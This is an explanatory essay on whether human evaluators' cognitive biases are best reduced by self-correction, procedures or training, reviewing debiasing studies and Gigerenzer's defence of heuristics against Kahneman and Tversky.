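The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave the most general form of the argument in a 2013 paper, *Why We Cannot Rely on Ourselves for Epistemic Improvement* ("epistemic" here means having to do with the accuracy of beliefs). Olson (2015) sets out his reasoning in *A Case for Epistemic Agency* in order to oppose it. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who want more accurate beliefs should concentrate on their systematic errors, which include cognitive biases. But people need a reason to try to correct a bias, and most see none because they think themselves less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. Those who do try have to correct their judgments whenever they are biased, only then, and by the right amount. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that someone might manage all this but thinks it improbable.

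Ahlstrom-Vij considers two alternatives to self-correction. People can bind themselves in advance, as a referee does by asking a journal's editor to remove the authors' names from manuscripts, or someone else can impose the constraint. A referee who binds herself no longer has to work out how much to correct, but she has no reason to ask if she already believes she is fair. Under an imposed constraint, the editor would have to remove the names whether or not she asked. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, a book published the same year, he defended this kind of interference with people's judgement for the sake of accuracy.

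Dustin Olson objects that Ahlstrom-Vij sets the standard too high. An archer who misses the target by three feet to the left and then by two feet to the right has overcorrected, but she has improved. She ends up closer because she moved her aim by five feet, which is less than twice her original error. Imperfect correction is often better than none, and anyone who demands perfection from individuals should demand it from procedures too.

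But the archer sees where her arrow lands, while Ms Green usually doesn't learn whether her correction was accurate. Her firm never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, so she cannot tell whether adding 10 points helped or adding 15 did harm. A weather forecaster is more like the archer, because he knows by the next evening whether it rained. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument is therefore strongest for evaluators who rarely learn the right answer, including most forensic examiners, referees and hiring panels.

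### The illusion comparison and the people who write the rules

Heuer's comparison with optical illusions supports a weaker conclusion than he drew from it. People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion still see unequal lines, but when asked which is longer, they correctly answer that neither is. Their knowledge corrects their judgement, and judgements are what evaluators have to deliver. This works because somebody has measured the lines. Fischhoff's briefed volunteers also had a rough measurement, the ten points in the worked example, but did not use it. Heuer wrote that they were "unable" to compensate, but the experiment shows only that they failed to. They may not have thought of subtracting ten points, or may have believed that the figure applied to other people. Fischhoff was more cautious, pointing out that when a briefing fails, researchers may have misunderstood the bias or explained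 it badly, or people may be unable to use a good explanation.

Explaining a bias to people sometimes reduces it. Fischhoff describes an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard in which participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. Participants kept the beliefs about their ability that the scores had given them, even after the experimenters revealed that the scores were invented. But these beliefs largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained why first impressions tend to persist and how to weaken them. Some of the warnings in Wilson and Brekke's survey also worked. Hindsight bias may be unusually hard to correct because people can't unlearn an answer on request. Heuer relies heavily on this bias to support his general claim that biases persist even when people are aware of them.

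The other weak point is that the people who design procedures have biases too. But they decide before any particular case comes up, so a committee that fixes its criteria in March can't tailor them to someone who applies in May. Designers can also take their time, consult critics and try a rule out before adopting it. Outsiders can read a written rule and compare its results for different groups of applicants, but they can't inspect an evaluator's impression of an applicant.

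These advantages do not protect against beliefs that the designers hold all the time. Dror's warning about software also applies to scoring sheets. If the committee thinks that an unbroken career is a sign of talent, its scoring will count against people who took years off to raise children, even if every member applies the criteria carefully. A biased rule skews every evaluation in the same direction, while a biased interviewer harms only the applicants she meets, and a colleague may disagree with her. Consistent scoring can also make a biased rule look objective.

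Institutions also tend to write new rules after a public failure, when hindsight bias is strongest. If Heuer is right, investigators will overestimate how predictable the failure was and how clearly earlier reports pointed to it. They are then likely to recommend a procedure that would have caught the last failure but will raise more false alarms than they expect. They could test the procedure on old cases, including many in which nothing went wrong, by having people apply it without knowing the outcomes.

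## The case for training people

Even a well-tested procedure leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. A referee who reads a manuscript without the authors' names still has to decide whether its argument is good. Advocates of training therefore want to improve the evaluator as well. They accept that warnings often fail, but they don't count a warning as training. In a 1982 review, Fischhoff listed four things a trainer can do: tell people about a bias, explain which way it pushes their judgements, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. The volunteers in his 1976 experiment, who tried to ignore circled quiz answers, received an explanation but no feedback or coaching. They had little chance to improve because they never found out how far off they were.

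### Missing rules and missing habits

Training is based on the idea that a biased answer often comes from something the person has not learned. The psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the word "mindware" for the rules and strategies that people can draw on when they reason. A recruiter who has never learned that small samples are unreliable cannot allow for it. Another recruiter may know the rule but not think of it when she reads a reference from someone who met the applicant once. Teaching can supply a missing rule, and practice with feedback might make applying it an effortless habit.

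Richard Nisbett and his colleagues found that people often know a statistical rule but fail to use it. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) describes an earlier experiment with everyday problems about luck and small samples. Most answers took chance into account when the problem was about something like a lottery. Slightly more than half did so when it was about sport or academic results, but only about a quarter did when it was about a matter of taste, such as which of two college courses a student should take after visiting each once. One visit is a small sample, like a few pulls on a slot machine, but people seldom think of it that way.

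Fong and colleagues tried to close this gap by teaching the law of large numbers, the rule that larger random samples tend to give a truer picture of the whole. Some participants read four pages about drawing gumballs from an urn. Others saw the rule applied to three everyday problems about things that can be measured objectively. Both groups then wrote answers to new problems. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays. A good answer is that the old man has seen far more results. After either kind of teaching, participants gave more statistical answers and better ones, and those who had learned from examples improved just as much on kinds of problem that the examples had not covered.

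However, the trained participants read in their test booklet that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, and the control group got no such hint. The result may only show that people can use a rule when reminded of it. In a later experiment, the team avoided this problem by questioning students from a statistics course in what seemed to be a telephone survey about sport. One question concerned regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, which helps explain why a star's second season often disappoints. Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, put the gain in statistical answers at d = 0.48 on one question and 0.42 on another.

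Longer study seems to have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not. The chemistry students also aged and spent years at university, so the gains in psychology and medicine probably came from what those students learned. Psychologists and physicians constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people, which chemists rarely have to do.

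These studies concern what people can do when they have time to think. Kahneman doubted that training could reach fast thinking, and PsyPost reports that he said in 2018 that people cannot improve their intuition. Wim De Neys, Esther Boissin and their colleagues have challenged this view with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

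In these experiments, participants answer each puzzle twice, first within seconds and then with as much time as they like. During the first attempt they often have to hold something else in memory too, which leaves almost no room for calculation. Trainees also work through a few similar puzzles and read why the tempting answer is wrong. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found that after this training, most French-speaking trainees got the puzzles right on the hurried first attempt. According to *Boosting debiasing*, a second session within a week helped almost everyone who had not yet benefited, and the effects lasted at least two months.

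So training can change a first answer, at least to a familiar type of puzzle. It is less clear whether training changes intuition more widely, because trainees may only have learned to recognise that type. In a master's thesis, Truong (2022) used diagrams to train people to avoid the conjunction error, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The lesson carried over to new problems even when Truong disguised its purpose, but these were also conjunction problems.

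### Games, videos and an unannounced test

A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the best-known trials of debiasing training. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for half an hour. In one of the games, the player searches for a missing neighbour and has to interpret the clues. After each level, experts define three biases, the game scores the player's decisions for those biases, and the player tries practice questions. The video covers the same biases with examples and advice, but gives no practice or feedback.

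The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining behaviour by character when the situation would explain it better. The second covered anchoring, reliance on representativeness, and projection, the assumption that others think and feel as we do. In each experiment, about 240 people finished the laboratory session and more than 190 took the later online test.

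| Experiment | Training | Fall in bias score right after | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, confirmation bias, attribution error | Game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| | Video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| | Video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. Right after the first experiment, its viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of telling the biases apart, and the game's players scored 59. But the players showed less bias in their own answers. This supports the trainers' claim that explaining a bias and practising against it have different effects. It doesn't show that feedback caused the players' lower bias, since the game also took twice as long and taught some logic and statistics that the video left out.

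These experiments had no untrained group, so nobody knows how much people would have improved just by taking the tests again. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe a similar trial in which one group watched a video unrelated to bias. That group was also less biased eight weeks later, though it improved less than people who had played a debiasing game. Morewedge and colleagues found that players improved on kinds of confirmation bias that their game had not covered. They took this as a sign of general learning, but practice with the tests could produce the same pattern.

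The article's effect sizes, which reach 1.80, also need care because, where it gives enough detail to check, the team divided the average change by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of people's scores. This puts the results on a different scale from most values of d. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the findings on anchoring, because the test questions for it agreed so poorly with one another that they could hardly have been measuring the same thing.

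People who have just played a game about bias may also guess that the next test concerns bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate students at a business school in Paris signed up to play the missing-neighbour game on a day of their choice. Around the same time, their ordinary courses included a case about a car-racing team, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. By an accident of scheduling, 182 of the 290 students in the analysis had played the game before they did the case, and 108 had not.

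In the case, the student leads the team and must either race or withdraw at a known cost. The possible winnings favour racing. One chart shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, and another shows those at which it has survived. The student must combine them to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The case is based on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather. The shuttle broke apart after launch.

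Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, the inferior option, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained ones. The difference of 13.4 percentage points is a relative reduction of 19 per cent, the figure in the journal's abstract. Some copies of the article incorrectly give 29 per cent. If training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one trainee in seven.

Because the students picked their own sessions, the better reasoners may have signed up early. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of resisting tempting answers. But the effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for those scores and for course grades, and when they looked only at students who had played within a day of the case. Of those 50 students, 50 per cent of the trained and 86 per cent of the untrained chose to race.

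A harder doubt is whether the training improved the students' reasoning or only made them more hesitant. The right answer in this case was also the cautious one, so either effect would have led more students to it. The trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, on which the correct answer depends. They were also less confident, though this did not account for their choices. A second case in which the bold decision was correct would have helped to settle the question.

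The evidence that the effect lasts is thin as well. Of the 57 students who had played six or seven weeks before the case, 63.2 per cent chose to race. Sellier and colleagues point out that this is not significantly worse than the 56.8 per cent among more recent players, but with so few people it is also not significantly better than the untrained group's 72.2 per cent.

### A semester of practice

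Bishop and colleagues tested a much larger amount of training. They compared 113 undergraduates in a critical thinking course with 284 in other introductory philosophy courses at the same university. The course taught five rules, and the teacher introduced each with a case that nearly everyone gets right. In one, somebody eats a chocolate bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students saw at once that this proves little, and agreed that a correlation alone does not establish a cause. For the rest of the semester they worked on harder cases where political opinions get in the way, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. When students forgot the rule, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

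For each test question, students read some facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave to accept it, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one question, a country passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3 per cent over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. At the end of the semester, the trained students did better on four of the five rules, with effect sizes (d) between 0.91 and 2.01. Sixteen months later, 94 students, including 28 from the course, answered new questions. Their average scores appear below. Lower scores are better because each conclusion had little or no support.

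| Rule | End of semester: trained | End of semester: others | 16 months later: trained | 16 months later: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone | 2.32 | 4.26 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.04 | 4.86 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Ignore money and time that cannot be recovered (sunk costs) | 1.54 | 5.38 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Compare an option with its alternatives (opportunity costs) | 2.39 | 5.45 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
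| Don't expect independent events to even out (gambler's fallacy) | 1.93 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the first four rules, but that calculation combines all three rounds of testing. The 16-month averages alone give a d of 0.64 for regression to the mean, 0.97 for correlation, 1.32 for sunk costs and 1.52 for opportunity costs. Even the smallest is impressive so long after a course. The course showed no effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because students had little room to improve. They already averaged about 2.2 on that question before the semester began.

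The test included two reasonably good arguments to check whether the training had simply made students harder to convince. At 16 months, the trained students rated one of them 5.57 and the other students rated it 6.27, so the trained students may have been a little too sceptical. That gap is much smaller than the gaps on sunk costs and opportunity costs.

The main weaknesses are that students chose their own courses, that a single question measured each bias, and that three-quarters of the trained students did not take the last test. The questions also came from a team that included the course's teacher, and their format never changed, so a student who recognised it could remember what answer was expected. Despite these weaknesses, the result shows that trained students can still apply a rule to a short written problem, but not that they use it when nobody has set them one.

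### What the average trainee gains

The average over many trials is a better guide than individual successes, which attract attention. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 that measured whether students committed biases, training had an average effect of g = 0.26. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, was 0.14 to 0.39.

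If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.26 means that the average trainee scores higher than about 60 per cent of untrained people, up from 50 per cent without training. A randomly chosen trainee would outscore a randomly chosen untrained person about 57 times in 100. If half of untrained people made a particular mistake, about 40 per cent of trained people would still make it, so training would not help most of the people who were prone to it.

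Even this figure may be too high. Every trial had an unclear or high "risk of bias", which here means flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. There were also some signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that education can reduce bias on the tasks it targets, but nobody yet knows how far this improves decisions outside the classroom.

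The Paris trial fits this average better than its publicity suggests. A standard conversion turns its 72.2 and 58.8 per cent into a d of about 0.33, inside the range from the meta-analysis. Bishop and colleagues' results are far above that range, perhaps because a semester of practice helps much more than an hour, or because their test closely matched their teaching. Results also vary with the people trained. In *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, Stoycheff reports a d of 0.51 for teachers but only 0.11 for learners.

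Trainers reply that a low average partly reflects poor teaching. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, who worked on the meta-analysis, says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. This is plausible, but the published abstract is more cautious, saying that researchers still need to find out which methods work best. Direct comparisons mostly favour practice. Korteling and colleagues count eight studies that compared games with other training, and the games did better in most. But in one study no game beat the video after 12 weeks, and in another a game did no better than a slideshow, though combining the two worked best.

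Researchers also disagree about which biases training can reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post about the meta-analysis, calls confirmation bias "almost impossible to budge" but says overconfidence responded well to feedback. The meta-analysis also lists representativeness as hard to overcome. Yet Morewedge and colleagues found some of their largest effects on representativeness, and the game reduced confirmation bias too. The results may conflict partly because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. The definition of confirmation bias may also matter, since these tests mostly define it as looking for evidence that could only support a hypothesis. People can learn to look for contrary evidence and still dismiss it when they find it.

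Korteling and colleagues make a similar objection to the whole literature. They searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that tested them without their knowledge on a realistic task of a different kind. Only 12 studies qualified, and 11 used games or videos. Only the Paris trial met the standard for transfer to a new setting. Korteling and colleagues suspect that trainees often learn a "trick" that works in one kind of task without changing their underlying way of thinking, and they conclude that there is too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life.

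Korteling and colleagues set a reasonable standard for transfer, but they are too harsh on the one study that met it. They say it showed transfer in about 19 per cent of the students, which they consider too low to be substantial. The 19 per cent is the relative reduction in bad decisions, and it does not directly measure how many students applied what they had learned. Changing one decision in seven with less than two hours of training would matter a good deal where mistakes have serious consequences. Korteling and colleagues also left out research on better reasoning that did not explicitly study cognitive biases, which excluded the work on statistical training that provides some of the older evidence for transfer.

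In the review, Korteling and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for pessimism. They think the brain works any information it receives into its existing connections and cannot delete it at will, so an irrelevant number or a known outcome will always have some influence. This explanation fits anchoring and hindsight bias, where people cannot unlearn the information, but it fits sunk costs less well. A manager can remember that a project has cost a million dollars and still follow the rule that unrecoverable money should not affect the next decision.

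Bishop and colleagues distinguish biases that arise because people use a poor rule from those that come from associations, such as stereotypes, or resemble optical illusions. Their course dealt only with poor rules, which teaching is most likely to correct. Ms Green, the law partner who marked down a black applicant, may already believe that race should not count. A better rule would do little for her unless she could tell when she was breaking it.

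### Whether expertise protects

Practice alone may not reduce bias. Years of work provide more practice than any course, but Dror thinks experienced evaluators can be more biased, because they have more expectations. The evidence suggests that much depends on whether the work gives clear, frequent feedback. Morewedge and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that training serves experts well in weather forecasting, firefighting and chess. But in parole decisions, personnel evaluation and psychological testing, even highly trained professionals are less accurate than very simple mathematical formulas. A parole board, like Ms Green's firm, never finds out how the people it turned down would have done.

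Skill also tends not to transfer beyond the area where people acquired it. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. Physicians, like patients, change their preferred treatment when the same results are given as death rates instead of survival rates. People often fail to notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they know how to solve.

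In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They compared analysts who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and war for a European government with students on master's courses in the same field. The final results cover 116 students and 56 analysts, at least half of the country's total. The researchers had expected the analysts to show less confirmation bias only on questions about risk, but the analysts also did better on unrelated questions. The overall difference was large, with a d of about 0.8 when calculated from the published test.

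This is good evidence that these analysts were less biased than the students, but not that their work made them so. The government had selected them, they were 20 years older on average (around 43 versus 23), and nearly half already knew something about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students. The difference remained after Heerma van Voss and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience, but the groups' ages overlapped too little for such adjustments to reliably separate the effect of the job from that of age. The analysts were also just as likely as the students to think themselves less biased than other people.

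Both groups then took about 40 minutes of training, a short lecture followed by the racing case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both, but on average more than 35% of the analysts' answers still showed it. The study had no untrained group and gave the second test straight after the session, so it does not show how much of the fall was due to practice with the questions or how long the improvement lasted.

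### From trainees to working evaluators

Few people claim that training can replace procedures. Morewedge and colleagues recommend it alongside better incentives and better ways of presenting information, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues think that structured methods of analysis could add to its benefits. Once a game or video exists, training another person costs very little. A trained evaluator can also use the skill in a meeting or interview that no rule covers. These are good reasons for an institution to offer training, provided that it does not drop a safeguard in the belief that trained staff no longer need it.

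For evaluators, the biggest gap in this research is the choice of biases. Korteling and colleagues' list of the biases covered in the 12 studies does not include the halo effect, order effects, hindsight bias or allegiance to the side that pays. Outcome bias and overconfidence appear in only one study, which found no lasting improvement on either. Most trials have concentrated on biases of interest to the intelligence agency that funded them. A hiring panel or a forensic laboratory cannot assume that a game about confirmation bias will also stop its members from favouring attractive applicants or the prosecution.

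Researchers have also mostly measured whether training reduces bias, but evaluators need it to improve accuracy. Someone who learns to distrust every first impression may show less bias but also reject impressions that were right. Trainees who apply a new rule inconsistently may also make noisier judgements. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, most debiasing efforts in one medical review were partly successful, but there is little evidence on whether they reduce diagnostic errors.

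A forensic laboratory could directly test whether training improves real evaluations. It could train half of its examiners, chosen at random, and some months later mix fingerprints from known sources into everyone's ordinary casework without telling the examiners which prints they were. If the trained examiners made fewer mistakes on those prints, the laboratory would have evidence that studies using games, classrooms or business cases have not yet provided.

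## The case that biases are sensible shortcuts

Training and procedures both treat a bias as a fault. Some psychologists think that many of these supposed faults are good habits of thought, which look like errors only because experimenters asked odd questions or judged the answers by the wrong standard. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued this for more than thirty years. If he is right, training staff out of these habits could make their judgements worse.

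### Shortcuts and their surroundings

Under what Gigerenzer calls ecological rationality, a shortcut is rational when it suits the environment in which a person uses it, so whether it is a defect depends on where people use it. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) credits the idea to Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because studying only one blade does not explain how scissors cut.

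Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. San Diego does, and 62 per cent of the American students and all of the German ones said so. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they chose the city they recognised. This usually works because people hear more about large cities than small ones. A similar reliance on fame misled the people who heard Tversky and Kahneman's list of names, because the experimenters had chosen the names so that fame did not indicate which group was larger.

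A shortcut known to be biased can still beat a more thorough method. Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued this in 2009, using the rule that mean squared error equals squared bias plus squared noise. Suppose a firm wants to predict applicants' performance from 12 facts about each of them, but has records of only 30 past employees. It could use the records to calculate a weight for each fact. The weights would depend heavily on who happened to be among the 30, so the predictions might have no bias but a noise of 10 points, which gives a mean squared error of 100. Or the firm could count how many of the 12 facts favour the applicant. This ignores that some facts matter more than others, so every prediction might be off by the same 6 points, which gives an error of 36. With thousands of records, the noise from calculating weights might fall to 3 points and the error to 9, making the thorough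 method more accurate.

This argument defends a bias only when accepting it reduces some larger error. It does not defend a forensic psychologist's bias towards the side that pays, because that bias does not reduce a larger error.

### Breast screening in percentages and in counts

Gigerenzer's best evidence concerns base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, asked how likely a forty-year-old woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive in routine screening. Of women that age who go for routine screening, 1 per cent have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it.

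Bayes' rule gives the answer by dividing the chance of having cancer and testing positive by the whole chance of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8 per cent

Most people guess far higher. In an informal survey by David Eddy, 95 of 100 physicians answered a nearly identical question with a figure between 70 and 80 per cent (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004, *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*). Eddy thought they had confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

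The same facts are much simpler as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of these have cancer, which is again 7.8 per cent. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies, because a doctor would get them by keeping a tally of her patients. She would not need to think about the base rate separately, because if the disease were more common, her tally would contain more sick people.

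Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg. They accepted an answer only if it was exactly right and the student's notes showed a valid method. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report similar tests on medical students, physicians and lawyers. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis of the whole literature. Their analysis covered 35 studies, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*.

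| Who answered | Correct answers with percentages | Correct answers with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, 15 problems | 16% | 46% |
| Medical students, four diagnostic tests | 18% | 57% |
| Physicians, the same four tests | 10% | 46% |
| Lawyers and law students, DNA evidence | 3% | 45% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

The 48 physicians had practised for 14 years on average, and each solved two problems in each format. One of them, the 59-year-old director of a university clinic, put the chance of breast cancer at 90 per cent by adding the test's 80 per cent success rate to its false alarm rate of about 10 per cent. He told the interviewer to ask his daughter, who was studying medicine. Then he read that 30 of every 10,000 people have bowel cancer, that 15 of those 30 test positive, and that 300 of the people without cancer also test positive. He said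 this was easy and correctly answered 15 out of 315.

So a physician can make a gross error with percentages and still be able to reason correctly. But the meta-analysis also shows that about three-quarters of answers are wrong even with natural frequencies. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the written calculations of 180 students at Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers. In 49 per cent of the problems that gave counts, the students converted the counts into percentages. Only 9 per cent of these answers were right, compared with 61 per cent when students kept the counts. Weber and colleagues blame German schools, which mostly teach probability with percentages. But the students chose their own method, so those who kept the counts may have understood the problem better to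 begin with.

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that the human mind evolved to work with counts, because people have always encountered events one at a time, while percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe the main rival explanation, the nested sets account. On this account, counts help because they show which group is part of which, as the 8 women are part of the 10.

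One of Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's own results supports the rival account. They also gave the medical students a shorter version in percentages, which for breast screening would state that 0.8 per cent of women have cancer and test positive, and that 10.3 per cent test positive in all. This version contains no counts, but it leaves the reader little sorting into groups to do. The medical students' success rate rose from 18 to 50 per cent, close to the 57 per cent they achieved with natural frequencies. A similar change raised the Salzburg students' success rate only from 16 to 28 per cent, so counts probably have some further advantage for people with less training.

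### Stopping early

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues defend biases in another way. Thinking takes time and effort, and they ask how a person with limited amounts of both should use them. They call a way of thinking "resource-rational" if no other would give better results for the same time and effort. In 2018, they applied this idea to anchoring.

Suppose a referee reads that a colleague gave a grant proposal 50 points. With unlimited time, she would settle on 70. She starts from 50, and each round of thought halves the gap between her score and 70. She thinks for another round only if it would bring her score more than 2 points closer to 70.

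| Rounds of thought | Remaining error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 8 | 9.25 |

Her best choice is to stop after three rounds, at 67.5 points, but this sensible decision produces a bias because 67.5 is still too close to her colleague's score. If her time were twice as valuable, she should stop after two rounds, at 65.

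In the full model, the thinker makes a series of small random changes to the estimate and tends to keep those that make it more plausible. The error shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, while each step takes the same time, so stopping early is still worthwhile. Lieder and his colleagues showed that this model reproduces ten known findings about anchoring. They also ran experiments that set separate penalties for time and for errors. Participants moved further from the anchor when the penalty for errors was high, and less far when the penalty for time was high. Setting the penalties in advance matters because a theorist who could choose them afterwards could make almost any mistake look optimal.

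The model explains why people stop adjusting too soon better than it explains why they start from a bad number. A sensible person would ignore a spin of a wheel because, unlike a colleague's score, it carries no information. This may be partly why the evidence for an effect is weakest for random anchors. Other psychologists think that anchors work mainly by bringing to mind facts that fit them, in which case people may adjust very little.

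A more practical problem in evaluations is that the referee spends the time, while her errors harm the applicant. The best point for her to stop examining an application may be far too early for him, so the funding agency has good reason to change the conditions under which she works.

### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

Much of the argument between Gigerenzer and the founders of bias research concerned an imaginary woman called Linda. Participants read a description that makes her sound like a feminist, then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

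In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that people may be reading the question intelligently. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible, and between 20 and 50 per cent of participants seem to take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. If experimenters instead ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate falls to 20 per cent or less. He also noted that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, so on their view the question about Linda has no correct mathematical answer.

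Kahneman and Tversky defended their work in a 1996 article, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They accepted that counts reduce the error in Linda's case, and pointed out that they had reported this themselves in 1983. But they argued that people also misjudge counts. In one experiment, people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" were in four pages of a novel, and gave an average of about 13. Others estimated how many seven-letter words had "n" as the sixth letter, and gave about 5. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so there cannot be fewer words of the second kind. They added that most people accept the rule for single events when it is obvious. For example, hardly anyone thinks a man is more likely to die within a week than within a year.

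Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed counts cure every bias, and that his theories predict when counts will fail. He wrote that the result about "ing" words depends on asking the two questions separately, so nobody contradicts himself. He also complained that "representativeness" and "anchoring" were labels that could explain any result after the fact. Researchers could cite representativeness if people neglected a base rate and anchoring if they gave it too much weight.

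Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument about "ing" words, at least for evaluators. A referee or an examiner usually sees one file at a time, so an inconsistency that appears only across separate judgements can still do harm. Gigerenzer's complaint about labels is fair, because an institution can't use a theory that fits both outcomes to work out which error to guard against.

The dispute continued after Tversky died in 1996. In 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, ran joint experiments on Linda-type problems with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for counts instead of probabilities removed the error under some wordings but not others, and the two men still disagreed about why. Keith Stanovich and Richard West reasoned that if the usual answer about Linda is the intelligent one, students who score high on ability tests should give it more often. Those students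 gave it less often, though ability made no such difference on some base-rate problems.

Gigerenzer has since argued that many supposed biases do little harm. He and two colleagues found over 100 studies in which people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. In theory, a trader could drain such people of money by selling them one swap after another. None of the studies showed this happening, and a search of more than a thousand articles on other breaches of logic found no evidence of harm either. However, few experimenters follow their participants to see whether their errors harm them, so these results mostly show how little anyone knows about the harm. In an evaluation, errors also mainly harm people other than the evaluator.

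Gigerenzer has a stronger point about how experiments changed. Before 1970, psychologists often used real urns and dice and let people learn. As a doctoral student, Tversky gave each of his participants 1,000 trials. Later experiments mostly used short written problems without feedback, and found much worse reasoning. This is a good reason not to call people irrational in general, but it is less reassuring about hiring panels and parole boards, which get about as little feedback as the participants in those later experiments.

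The philosophers who named these quarrels the "rationality wars" thought that the two sides mostly agreed, and that one simply described human reasoning more favourably than the other. Gigerenzer rejects this because he thinks they disagree about what good reasoning is. But many biases in evaluation are errors whichever side is right. When experts for the prosecution give an offender a higher score than experts for the defence do, the two groups cannot both be right under any theory of probability.

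### Whether biases are hard-wired

Gigerenzer's results also bear on the claim that biases are part of the brain's design. Korteling and colleagues give the most detailed version of this claim. They trace many biases to four features of the brain as a network of nerve cells:

- It links things that occur together, even by coincidence, as when an athlete comes to trust a lucky pair of underpants.
- It takes in information more easily when the information fits what is already there, which they think produces confirmation bias.
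- It cannot discard information once it has received it.
- It concentrates on whatever is most active and overlooks what is missing.

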